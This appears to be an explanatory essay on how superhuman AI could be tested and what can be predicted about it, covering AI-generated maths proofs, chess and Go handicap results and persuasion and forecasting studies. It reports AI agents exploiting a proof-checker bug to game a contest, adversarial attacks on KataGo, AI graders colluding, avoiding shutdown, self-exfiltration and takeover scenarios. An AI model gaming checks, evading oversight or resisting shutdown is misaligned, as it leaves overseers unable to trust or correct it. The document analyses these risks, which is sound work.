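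Outside checking has been slow. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his own area. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), he found seven of them relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve. Testers would need that list too, because the successes alone don't show what kinds of problem the model can't solve.

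Some of the writing is very hard to follow. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and said that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". Even an expert on the problem couldn't grade the proof, which may still be correct.

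The value of a Lean proof is clearest for a result about the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly prime numbers are spaced. OpenAI's model produced a claimed proof that the function has no zeros in a region where nobody had ruled them out before. The proof is 199 pages long, but the Lean statement of the result is nine lines and uses a standard definition of the function. Other people have rerun the Lean check, so mathematicians can read the nine lines and accept the result before they understand the proof.

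By contrast, the model's paper on whether an algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions depends on new results in two other papers from the same release. If each of the three papers independently had a 90% chance of being right, the main conclusion would have only a 73% chance of being properly supported.

### What a machine-checked proof establishes

A Lean check covers only the Lean code, not the written proof it was translated from. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, illustrate this with the claim that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² and asked for the same argument in Lean. That product is −1 when *x* is 0. ChatGPT wrote a valid Lean proof of the claim using the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and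 Lean accepted it even though the written proof was still wrong.

They found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's best-known result. In September 2026, the company announced a solution to a version of the Navier-Stokes problem, which asks whether equations for the motion of fluids can break down. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and 17 more to formalise and verify it. At one point, the written paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean theorem uses five, which is weaker. Elsewhere, the two versions reach different bounds by different arguments.

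Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The Lean version is enough to test whether the system can prove the theorem, but someone who wants to learn from the paper or reuse one of its intermediate results also needs the written argument to be right.

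They also prove that no program can faithfully translate every mathematical text into a formal language, because resolving the ambiguities can be even harder than deciding which programs will ever stop. The proof concerns the worst possible texts, so a program might still translate most ordinary papers correctly. But it means a fully automatic test can't guarantee that the formal statement matches what people meant to ask.

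Experts also have to decide whether a result is new and whether it matters. SiliconANGLE (2026) makes this point about ten results OpenAI published in August. OpenAI had said there had been no progress on the main result of these problems for at least a decade, but experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting solutions used recent ideas without properly citing them. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes another collection of unsolved problems, which Epoch sorts by importance based on mathematicians' opinions. A machine can count how many of these problems a system has solved, but the importance of each solution depends on people's opinions.

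The largest claims may take longest to settle. In late October, OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang-Mills theory, part of the basis of modern physics, is mathematically sound. It has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. In the same week, OpenAI announced a disproof of a well-known hypothesis about how fast computers can solve certain problems. The disproof is public and has a Lean version, but Inc. Russia reports that three specialists will still check it, including two who helped develop the hypothesis in 1999.

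### Is a general test possible?

Mathematics is unusually easy to check, but Genewein and colleagues regard the general problem of testing AI beyond human level, which they call the "Evaluation Problem", as unsolved. People can no longer compare the system's answers with their own, or can't do so fast enough, and nobody knows how to build a finite, practical test of general superhuman intelligence. Such a test would have to measure more than performance on separate tasks.

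Gaps in testing matter a great deal when a definition covers virtually all cognitive tasks. Suppose a fifth of these tasks can be graded only by expert judgement. Even if a system passed every other test, testers could confirm its superiority on only 80% of tasks. They might reasonably guess that it was superhuman at the rest, but the abilities of current systems are uneven enough to make that guess unreliable.

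Capable systems also exploit mistakes in the tests. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated conference in which AI agents had to prove increasingly difficult conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. Other agents heard about the trick and used it too. Epoch's Erdős set guards against this particular trick by keeping its own copy of each statement, but the agents' success shows that a mechanical check can fail when its software has a bug.

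Genewein and colleagues suggest that testers could either automate the creation of benchmarks or give systems open-ended goals such as scientific progress. Open-ended goals have no obvious ceiling, but successes may be rare and slow to confirm. OpenAI's manuscripts illustrate the problem, since the model did its work far faster than mathematicians can read it.

#### Automatically generated tests

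Genewein and colleagues cite SuperARC as a promising example. It builds on ARC-AGI, a series of tests in which a system has to work out unfamiliar rules. SuperARC generates puzzles at chosen levels of Kolmogorov complexity, the program length that the Legg-Hutter score uses to weight tasks. Generating a puzzle from a program also provides its answer, so a computer can keep making harder puzzles without needing an expert to grade the solutions.

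The chosen level of complexity is only approximate, because nobody can compute it exactly. A sequence can also have more than one reasonable continuation. After 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, the next number could be 32, if each number doubles, or 31, if the numbers count the regions made by joining points on a circle. If the generator used the circle rule, a system that chose the simpler doubling rule would lose marks. Showing more terms makes this less likely.

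Such a test could show that a system finds hidden patterns better than any person. It would not show that the system is also better at running a company, just as a program's success at IQ puzzles would not.

#### Contests between systems

AI systems can also set problems for each other. One could hide a fault in a large program for another to find. Since the first system placed the fault, it can mark the answer even if no human programmer could. If the systems take turns at each role, testers can rank them, and the problems should get harder as the systems improve.

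The ranking would apply only to finding and hiding faults. A system that found a real fault nobody had planted would unfairly get no credit unless a mechanical check confirmed it. Two systems with the same blind spot would also never set each other a problem that exposed it.

#### Consistency checks

A tester can sometimes show that a system is wrong without knowing the right answer. Suppose an AI gives a 70% chance that a company will go bankrupt next year and, when asked separately, a 45% chance that it won't. The two should add up to 100%, but they total 115%, so at least one is off by at least 7.5 points. Similarly, if changing only the patient's name changes a diagnosis, at least one of the diagnoses is wrong.

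These checks take little effort and work even on tasks that otherwise depend on expert judgement. But passing them is weak evidence of ability, because a system that answers 50% to every yes-or-no question never contradicts itself in this way. A very capable system could also be consistently wrong if all its mistakes came from one false belief.

Comparing OpenAI's written Navier-Stokes proof with its Lean version is a check of this kind. The comparison showed that the two differ, but both may be correct, so someone still has to work through the mathematics.

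#### Grading with the help of AI

AI can help experts do this much faster. Bastounis and colleagues asked ChatGPT to look for differences between the written proof and the Lean code, and in under four minutes it found the mismatch between four and five derivatives. It pointed to the relevant pages and lines, so the mathematicians could check the claim themselves. An AI used this way doesn't need to be trustworthy as long as people can verify the faults it reports, but they learn much less if it reports none.

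Asking an AI to grade the work is riskier. The mathematician writing in Information Age asked a weaker OpenAI model about the new manuscripts, and it described at least one high-profile result as "a serious hallucination". If that result turns out to be correct, the model made the same mistake as a grandmaster who rejects a stronger program's move. A more capable grader might do better, but it could share the mistakes of the system it is grading. In the example of the scans, an AI graded by an exact copy of itself would score 100% however often it was wrong.

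The simulated conference gives some reason for optimism about AI graders. Several agents objected to the cheating without being told to, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. The researchers who ran it think these agents could have contained the cheating if they had been able to punish it or call for help. But many other agents had joined in the cheating. Genewein and colleagues warn that AI referees would need safeguards against colluding with the systems they oversee or being persuaded by them.

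## What do fields where machines already outperform people show?

Machines passed the best human players at several board games years ago. The rules of these games determine who won, so nobody needs an expert to judge the machine's play. These games are therefore our best evidence of how much people can say about superhuman ability once it exists.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of superhuman AI, divided ability into stages in Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal*, an entry on a reference website. The stages compare a machine with the people who build or operate it, one field at a time:

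| Stage | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly infrahuman | The machine can't do anything its operators can't | Chess in 1966, against a master |
| Infrahuman | It is weaker but sometimes surprises them | Chess in 1986, against a master |
| Par-human | It wins some and loses some | Chess on a home computer in 1991, against a strong amateur |
| High-human | It performs as well as exceptional people | Chess just before 1996 |
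| Superhuman | It always wins | Chess in 2006 |
| Efficient | Human advice no longer improves its results | Chess in about 2016 |
| Strongly superhuman | It is better by orders of magnitude, or wins in ways that shock experts | First signs in Go in 2017 |
| Optimal | Nothing could do better | Checkers in 2007 |

The order can vary. People can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a program that plays it perfectly is optimal without being superhuman. A program can also be strongly superhuman without being efficient if it plays far better than masters overall but sometimes makes a move they can see is wrong.

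The chess dates are fairly accurate. Garry Kasparov, the world champion, beat IBM's Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996 and lost to an improved version by a single point in 1997. Other contests stayed close for years. In a 1997 tournament between 50 people and 50 programs, the programs won 151½ to 148½, and three prominent matches in 2002 and 2003 were drawn. In 2006 a program on an ordinary computer beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik, and nobody has organised a major match on equal terms since.

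Programs therefore took about a decade to go from rough equality to always winning, in a game with ratings and a clear winner. *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (If Anyone Builds It, 2025), a page that accompanies a book Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares, notes that there was no exact day when programs began to play at a human level, though they had done so by the time they could crush the world champion. The threshold was vague even for a single game, so we should expect it to be vaguer when the definition covers virtually all cognitive tasks.

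### When did people stop improving the machine's play?

The "efficient" stage resembles the "human obsolescence" that Genewein and colleagues considered as a definition of superintelligence. Chess players have been testing for it since 1998, when Kasparov introduced a form of the game in which each player consults a program. In 2005, two amateurs who were good at using chess software won a large online tournament for these human-program teams, called centaurs, ahead of several grandmasters.

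In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan compared 850 performances by centaurs (people playing with computer help) between 2005 and 2008 with about 850 by programs playing alone. He graded their moves with a stronger program from 2013. When he ranked the performances by how often the moves matched that program's first choice, centaurs took 85 of the top 100 places. When he ranked them by the average size of their mistakes, centaurs took slightly less than half of the top places. People were apparently still improving the programs' play in some respects, but it is unclear how many extra games this won.

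By 2017 a program playing alone had won a large centaur tournament, and the best centaur came third. Human help remained useful for longer in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use any program they like. Jon Edwards, a former correspondence world champion, explains in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* how he used to win. In one game, the programs of the time recommended a line that left him a pawn ahead. Edwards saw that his opponent could then block the position and draw, so he chose a different rook move. It led to a winning endgame that was too many moves ahead for the programs to calculate.

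According to Edwards, this changed when programs began to use neural networks. He won the 32nd world championship with only two wins, one from a clerical error. In another game from that final, he manoeuvred for dozens of moves to tempt a pawn forward. He then had to change plans because the rules allow a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the game ended in a draw on move 119.

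The next final ran from November 2022 to August 2025. Tani (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, records 126 draws and ten wins, and all ten wins followed the sudden death of one player. Ten people shared the title. The following final had already begun in December 2024 with only 15 players, because organisers couldn't find 17 qualified players willing to enter.

A program now does even the job of choosing between chess programs that disagree, according to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024).

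Yudkowsky's date of 2016, for which he asked readers to suggest a source, therefore looks about right for games lasting a few hours and several years too early for correspondence games. How long people remain useful depends on how long they have to think. The draws also make it hard to tell when people stop being useful. If a program already plays well enough to draw against anything, a person could find a slightly better move without changing the result. So we can't tell from the results whether people can no longer improve the program's play or whether it already plays too well for improvements to matter.

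### How large is the lead in chess?

Handicap games show the best chess programs' lead over people more concretely than the rating gap of more than 800 points. The program starts without one of its pieces, and the organisers look for the handicap at which a strong player breaks even. In games between masters, a player who loses a knight for nothing normally loses the game.

Leela Chess Zero is a free chess program that volunteers develop. In 2024 some of them trained a version especially for games that start a piece down, and Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports that it won 14 games, drew two and lost two against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman while playing without a knight. Results since then include:

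| Handicap | Human side | Time for each person | Score (Leela–human) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Aleksandr Lenderman | 15 minutes plus 10 seconds a move | 15–3 |
| Knight | Joel Benjamin | Classical, usually several hours a game | 3½–4½ |
| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 minutes plus 2 seconds a move | 14–2 |
| Rook | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 minutes plus 2 seconds a move | 9½–4½ |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | Mostly 3 minutes plus 2 seconds a move | 44½–14½ |
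| Rook | 17 players with an average rating of 2166 | 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move | 22–9 |
| Queen for a knight | Jeffery Xiong | Mostly 3 minutes plus 1 second a move | 14–20 |

The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025) notes that Nakamura was ranked second in the world when he lost the knight match. Restrepo's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs the handicap programs on two home computers, as saying that Nakamura had expected the larger handicap in the rook match to make more of a difference. Fabiano Caruana, another of the world's best players, lost 8½–½ at knight odds, also in fast games.

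The last row has the largest handicap, with Leela giving up its queen, the most powerful piece, and its opponent giving up only a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first strong player to come out ahead over a series of games. Three grandmasters and nine international masters tried at the slower of the two speeds offered, and only Xiong, whose blitz rating was above 2700, succeeded, after a losing record on his first day.

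#### Why thinking time matters

These scores would be misleading without the third column. Benjamin, who had hours to think, beat Leela with two wins, one loss and five draws, according to Kaufman's summary, which Blass quotes in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) describes another match, in which the grandmaster Awonder Liang lost six of ten fast games at knight odds and drew the other four. He won one of the match's remaining four games and drew three.

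The rook games allow a rough measurement of this effect. Without a rook, Leela performed like a player rated 2909 in fast games, above the best human's rating, but like one rated 2321 in classical games. The extra time was therefore worth almost 600 points to the people. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), which gives these figures, estimates that in a classical match Leela would be even with a player rated about 2400 when playing without a rook, and with one rated about 2600 when playing without a knight. Kaufman is not a neutral judge of his own programs, and the classical estimates come from few games, but he published the losses as well as the wins.

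Even with plenty of time, players had little room for error. After the Jerusalem games, Kaufman looked up each player's accuracy, a percentage that measures how closely their moves matched a strong program's judgement. Nobody who started a rook ahead won with an accuracy below 97%, and some players lost with an accuracy of 92%. Leela kept the position complicated until its opponent overlooked something.

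#### What the handicaps add to the rating

In 2006, people could already say that chess programs beat all human players and by roughly how many rating points, but few would have guessed that a program could start without a rook and still beat grandmasters. An ordinary program assumes its opponent will make the best replies. When it starts a rook down, it therefore rates nearly every move as losing and has little basis for choosing the one most likely to confuse a person. The volunteers who develop the chess program Leela had to train it separately to choose such moves.

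This training would probably help little in a normal game against another top program. So even within chess, a machine's lead over people can be measured in at least two ways, by how well it plays and by how well it exploits human mistakes. The second can grow while the first hardly changes, and the ratings alone would not have shown this.

Testers could use handicaps for other work too. For example, they could give a team of lawyers a month to prepare a case that an AI prepares in an hour, then add time or staff until the two sides did equally well. This would measure the AI's lead in familiar units, but only while an affordable amount of extra help let the people catch up.

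### Perfect play and strange defeats in Go

Go players also handicap their games, by letting the weaker side start with extra stones. Before 2016, some professionals thought they would need only one or two stones to compete evenly with a perfect player. After playing DeepMind's AlphaGo, they thought they would need more like three or four, according to Arbital.

These are impressions rather than measurements, and AlphaGo wasn't perfect, so the true number may be higher. But people had studied Go for more than two thousand years, and its best players still underestimated how much better anyone could play. This is a reason to be cautious when experts in any field say they are near the limit. However, the Go players were wrong by only about two stones, which is less than the handicap a professional might give a good amateur.

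Later work showed that top Go programs can also be much worse than they seem. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program that researchers trained solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It learned to get KataGo to build a ring of connected stones, and then to surround the ring. KataGo played as if the stones were safe until it was too late to save them, although human players spot the danger easily. The attack could succeed even when KataGo was given enough time to make ten million passes through possible continuations before each move.

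One of the researchers, a strong Go player, then learned the trick and used it without a computer's help to convincingly beat several programs that no human could beat in ordinary play.

KataGo's developer responded by adding games of this kind to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tests how well this worked. The researchers trained their attacker further, and it won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version of KataGo. The developer added more examples in February 2024. A new attacker then won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, which also searched 16 times as much before each move. The defence made the attack harder to carry out but left KataGo with a serious weakness. The researchers also found another attack, in which KataGo made a needless move that gave away two stones.

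KataGo probably has this weakness because it learned mostly from games against itself, in which such rings seldom matter. A system can therefore be far better than people in the situations it usually meets and worse than a beginner in a rare one. KataGo is superhuman if judged by its average result, but not by Yudkowsky's description of that stage, under which the machine always wins. Which standard matters depends on whether anyone is looking for the rare situation.

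This may offer only limited comfort to people who want to control a very capable AI, because the researchers could run KataGo on their own computers and practise against it as often as they liked. An AI that noticed the practice games, or that learned from its first defeat, would be much harder to exploit.

Some other famous victories came with conditions. In 2019 a program from OpenAI beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2, but both sides could choose from only a small fraction of the game's characters. Nobody has shown that the program would have won the full game.

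### How much headroom is there?

How far a machine can surpass people depends partly on how much room for improvement there is above the best human performance. Noughts and crosses leaves none. Checkers leaves a little, and its limit is known because researchers proved in 2007 that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Arithmetic leaves an enormous amount if speed counts, since a processor that does a billion sums a second is ten billion times faster than a person who needs ten seconds for one.

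Chess shows that the room for improvement in a single activity can depend on the opponent. The correspondence players' 126 draws suggest that the best programs, given days to think, are close to the point where no opponent could beat them. But the same kind of program can start a rook down against a master and win. Further progress would make little difference against a perfect opponent but a great deal against a person, which games between programs alone would not show.

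For most paid work, nobody knows how good the best possible performance would be. There is no perfect drug design or business plan to compare with, and the best existing ones show only what people have managed so far. The main dispute is about work that involves influencing people and anticipating events, where any advantage would also bring power.

### The dispute over strategy, persuasion and forecasting

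The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued that extra intelligence helps less as plans get longer (*AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"*, 2022). They compared planning to weather forecasting, where a sophisticated model easily beats a simple rule at predicting tomorrow's weather, but neither does much better than the seasonal average for a day several months away. If the same is true of politics and business, an AI would gain little from long-term planning. They also argued that people using AI tools for short-term tasks could compete with an AI that made its own long-term plans.

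In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think people are already close to the limit at these tasks, because most of the remaining error comes from the world's unpredictability rather than from the weakness of human brains.

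#### Strategy

The handicap games are some evidence against Barak and Edelman's argument. Neither Leela nor its opponents can calculate a game to its end. Leela wins through many small gains, and complicated positions help it because people make more mistakes in them than it does. A strategist doesn't have to predict the distant future if it can keep reacting better than its rivals.

Other parts of the chess record support Barak and Edelman's view. People playing against a program that started without a rook performed almost 600 rating points better when they had longer to think, and real strategists often have weeks. Correspondence players with good programs also hold their own against anyone, as Barak and Edelman would expect, though by now those players may only be passing on the program's moves. Chess also has no hidden information or sudden rule changes. Nobody has measured an equivalent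 machine lead over people in business or diplomacy, where it may take years to learn whether a decision was right and luck can easily outweigh skill.

#### Persuasion

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) directly compared AI with champion debaters and professional canvassers. AI was more persuasive than the debaters and nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

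Those are strong opponents, and real donations are better evidence than survey answers. The result shows that professional canvassers were well below the ceiling at this task, but not where the ceiling is. Suppose, for illustration, that canvassers persuade 2 people in 100 to give and an AI persuades 6. The AI is three times as effective, but 94 people still refuse. How many of them a later system could persuade may depend more on how firmly people hold their views than on how clever the system is.

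The finding is also compatible with the narrow form of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. Giving to charity costs money, but many donors are glad they gave, so persuading them is easier than persuading someone to hand over their savings or reveal a password. The finding is stronger evidence against the general idea that skilled people have already reached the limit of persuasion.

#### Forecasting

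Forecasters can work out part of the ceiling mathematically. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, counting 1 for an event that occurs and 0 for one that doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event has a true chance *p* and someone forecasts *f*, then on average

score = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)²

The first part is luck, which nobody can reduce, and the second is the forecaster's own error, which a better forecaster can reduce to zero. For an event with a true chance of 70%, a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 on average, 60% scores 0.22, and a perfect forecast of 70% scores 0.21, so someone who forecasts 60% can improve their average score by only 0.01.

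But the "true chance" depends on what evidence a forecaster has. An election may look like a 70% bet to someone who has read the polls and a 95% bet to someone who has also correctly worked out how undecided voters will behave. For the second person, the part due to luck is only 0.0475. An AI that could find and combine far more evidence than any team would lower the limit itself, at least for events that leave traces beforehand. It would have no advantage in predicting a fair coin toss.

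In *How well can large language models predict the future?* (October 2025), the Forecasting Research Institute compared the accuracy of human and AI forecasts. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, had a Brier score of 0.081 on its benchmark, compared with 0.101 for the best language model (lower is better). The institute extrapolated that models would match superforecasters around the end of 2026.

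That comparison measures the current gap between people and machines, but by itself it doesn't show how much better than people machines could become. If the lowest achievable score on those questions is about 0.08, superforecasters have already reached it and AI can only match them. If it is 0.04, AI could eventually cut their score in half. Models that only matched superforecasters would be consistent with both possibilities, and also with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which is about a meaningful lead over trained people. A better test would be whether models kept improving at the same rate after passing the superforecasters, on questions whose answers nobody could look up.

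## What can be said in advance about what such a system could do?

People can make some predictions about a very generally superhuman AI, even though nobody can list what it would do. They can sometimes tell who would win a contest without knowing how the winner would do it. They can also infer a minimum for the system's abilities from what human experts already do, and use physics and mathematics to rule out some feats.

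### Predicting the winner but not the moves

When Vinge, a science-fiction writer, tried to write about a mind much greater than a human one, the editor John Campbell replied, "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." By 1993 Vinge thought his fellow writers faced "an opaque wall across the future", and he could offer only analogies for what would happen a month or two after superhuman intelligence appeared.

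Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* uses Deep Blue to explain the logic. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play those moves and be just as good at chess. Its programmers played much worse than it did, so they could not have predicted each of its moves unaided.

Yudkowsky accepts that people cannot predict exactly what a smarter mind will do, but argues that they can still know something about it. Deep Blue's programmers knew it would try to win. As it became stronger, they could say less about its next move but could be more confident that it would win.

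He illustrates this with an imaginary machine called RandomBlue. Suppose you give a probability to every move Deep Blue might make. If it has 20 legal moves and you have no idea which it will play, you give each one 5%. RandomBlue picks its move at random, using your probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both machines, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue. A move you thought very unlikely probably has a strength you missed if Deep Blue plays it, but is probably a blunder if RandomBlue does.

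This works in chess because everyone knows the program's goal, the program has an opponent, and the game leaves room to play better than people do. In noughts and crosses, a superhuman mind could only draw with a careful child. People disagree about how much room there is in politics or persuasion, as the previous section described.

An AI that is better than people will probably beat them when they are its opponents, but it may still fail at a task that nobody has ever completed. Suppose a company asks its AI for a material that conducts electricity without resistance at room temperature. The AI will probably get further than human chemists would, but it will fail if no such material can exist.

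The goal may also be unknown, since a company can ask for higher profits and get a system that pursues something else. Yudkowsky thinks we could still infer a little, just as explorers who found superconducting cables in an alien machine could guess that the cables carried electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity was for. Similarly, Genewein and colleagues describe "instrumental convergence", the tendency of systems with very different goals to take the same useful steps, such as acquiring energy and computing hardware and avoiding being switched off. This makes some behaviour predictable even when the goal is unknown, but not how much energy or hardware a system would try to acquire or whether it would take them from people.

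Outside games, we also don't know all the rules. In an example from Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, a novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board but knows that it won't knock the board over. Nobody can identify such limits for a system that acts in the real world. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* compares our position to that of someone in the 11th century looking at the blueprint of an air conditioner. They might not recognise it as a way to cool a room even if someone told them about it in advance.

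### Would people lose a contest with it?

Yudkowsky and Soares apply this reasoning to a conflict between AI and humanity. *If Anyone Builds It* defines a superintelligence as an AI so capable that neither individuals nor real groups of people can compete with it in any practically important domain. People would lose a conflict with such a system by definition, so the dispute is about whether anyone can build one and whether its goals would conflict with ours.

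Yudkowsky and Soares argue from simple claims rather than a theory of intelligence. They argue that AI will probably acquire whatever lets people, but not chimpanzees, build rockets and cities, and will then surpass people. Powerful AIs will probably also pursue their own goals stubbornly, they argue, because stubbornness is useful for many tasks. They also think an AI could cause human extinction without being superintelligent, and the takeover scenario in their book starts with AIs only slightly smarter than people.

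Some critics doubt that one system would ever face the rest of the world alone. An article in Understanding AI predicts a "pluralistic and competitive economy" much like today's, rather than one dominated by a single AI. One of its readers added that by then other AIs would have fixed the security flaws that a new system might exploit. This is a good objection to any forecast that assumes a future AI would face today's defences. It is less reassuring if one system is far ahead of the others, or if the rival AIs don't serve people either.

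*Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* disputes the assumption that the human brain is an inefficient computer. If evolution has brought the brain close to the physical limits, engineers have less room to improve on it. One reply was that most of the energy people produce doesn't go into running brains. A brain uses about 20 watts, so a one-gigawatt power station could supply 50 million machines that were no more efficient than a brain. A company may therefore be able to buy far more thinking than fits into one skull, even if brains can't be made more efficient. However, 50 million ordinary minds are not the same as one much better mind, so the reply shows only that machines could be superhuman in quantity.

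Whether the critics or Yudkowsky and Soares are right depends largely on how big an advantage the AI has over people with good tools. If the advantage is modest, the outcome could depend on rivals, security measures and bad luck. If it is enormous, these things matter less, but the claim that it would be enormous needs evidence beyond the definition of very generally superhuman AI.

### Assuming that it sees what we see

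Yudkowsky suggests we assume that very capable systems won't make any mistake we can spot in advance. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* calls a system "efficient" relative to you if you can't predict its real errors.

For beliefs, this means you can't tell whether its estimates are too high or too low. A superintelligence wouldn't know the exact number of hydrogen atoms in a star. But if you could work out that its estimate was 10% too high, it could presumably work that out too and correct the figure. Share prices behave roughly this way. They are often wrong, but hardly anyone can reliably predict which large companies' shares will rise by 10% next month.

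A system may be so good at planning that you can't think of a better way for it to achieve its goal than the one it chooses. Imagine such an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. If someone predicts that it will follow plan X, and you think plan Y would produce more paperclips, you should expect the AI not to choose X, unless Y has a flaw you missed or X is better than it looks. The AI might also choose a plan that neither of you has thought of.

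This is useful for security. If a team lists twenty ways an AI could copy itself out of a company's computers, it should assume the AI will think of all twenty, and not rely on a defence that works only if the AI overlooks one. The team doesn't have to predict which way the AI would choose, or whether it would try at all.

Efficiency is much more doubtful as a description of real systems. Yudkowsky says that nothing is efficient in its choice of plans outside very limited domains, and that large companies certainly aren't. For example, a company's share price often jumps when it fires its chief executive, because outsiders had seen for years that keeping the executive was a mistake.

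An Arbital reader objected that efficiency is enough for many of the effects people care about but hardly ever necessary. An AI could be very valuable or very dangerous while making mistakes that people can predict. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* makes the same point about a leading chess program. People understand some positions better than Stockfish does, but it would still beat any human in an ordinary game.

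Another reader tried to prove that any superintelligence must be efficient. Such a system would correct any bias it detected, and it should be better than people at predicting its own remaining errors, since that is also a task, so people couldn't predict an error that it can't. The proof works only if the system is better at *every* task. Greenblatt's definition covers "virtually all" tasks, and the few exceptions could include finding the system's own blind spots. The Go program KataGo had such a blind spot when it failed to detect that its ring of stones was in danger.

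Assuming that an AI is superhuman is riskier for some purposes than for others. A security team that overestimates an AI wastes some money, but a hospital that assumes its AI's strange prescriptions are brilliant could kill patients. A new system has no record in medicine to justify that trust, whereas an ordinary chess player is right to trust a program's strange moves because programs have won so many games.

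### The least such a system could do

By definition, a very generally superhuman AI can do virtually any cognitive task better and faster than the best human experts. Suppose its owner runs 10,000 copies, each working ten times as fast as a person. Together they do

10,000 × 10 = 100,000 expert-years of work a year

before any losses. If a third of that time goes on coordination and half of the rest on waiting for results, about 33,000 expert-years remain, which is comparable to the output of a whole specialised research field.

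In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies of an AI working at 10 to 100 times human speed. One million copies at the lower speed would do ten million expert-years of work a year. Fortune (2026) reports that he returned to the phrase in January 2026, warning that AI of this kind could arrive within one or two years and might be the most serious threat to national security in a century. This warning doesn't depend on AI having ideas beyond human reach, because so many experts working for one owner would be alarming even without them.

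The definition doesn't determine how many copies could run. Greenblatt limited the cost of top-expert-dominating AI but set no limit for the level above, very generally superhuman AI. If a single copy needed an entire data centre, its owner might get only ten expert-years of work per year from it, though of much better quality.

Several advantages would grow as computing power became cheaper. Genewein and colleagues list six:

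- **Input and output:** current language models can already take in several books in seconds.
- **Thinking speed:** more computing power lets a system take each step faster or explore more possibilities at once.
- **Memory:** a system can hold far more in mind than a person and remember large parts of the internet.
- **Changing hardware:** a system can move to a better computer, perhaps while it is still running.
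- **Exact copying:** a copy has all of the original's experience as well as its abilities, and its owner can pause or restore it.
- **Shared learning:** what one copy learns can go straight to the others.

Being able to copy AI researchers would make research teams unusually flexible. Genewein and colleagues think a company could increase its number of AI researchers about twentyfold within hours by moving computing power from other work, whereas training that many more human researchers takes years. An AI chief executive might also talk to every employee personally, which would reduce the need for layers of management.

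These advantages have limits. An AI can't always learn a skill from recordings of someone else using it, because it doesn't see what would have happened if it had acted differently. Genewein and colleagues mention Neil Lawrence's argument that people form deep, simple ideas about the world partly because they communicate so slowly. A machine that can exchange everything in full may need such ideas less, and so may never learn to form them.

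#### Work is not the same as results

The strongest objection to the floor is that it counts work, when a project may be short of something else. Amodei himself makes this argument. According to Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence*, he urges people to think about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much a little more intelligence would help with a particular task. A very capable AI would still have to search for a cure for cancer, and the search needs more than intelligence.

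For example, suppose a project takes people ten years and part of that time goes on waiting for experiments:

| Share of time spent waiting | Duration with thinking ten times faster | Duration with instant thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.9 years | 1 year |
| 30% | 3.7 years | 3 years |
| 60% | 6.4 years | 6 years |

If experiments take up six years of a ten-year project, even infinitely fast thinking wouldn't halve the project's length. Extra copies of the system could work on other projects meanwhile, but this one would still take at least six years.

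The table assumes the AI needs the same experiments as people. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence* explains why it might not. A good programmer may find a plan with half as many steps and also finish each step in half the time, so the whole job takes a quarter as long. In a large project, with plans inside plans, such advantages multiply. Someone who does 20% better at each of ten levels does about six times as well overall.

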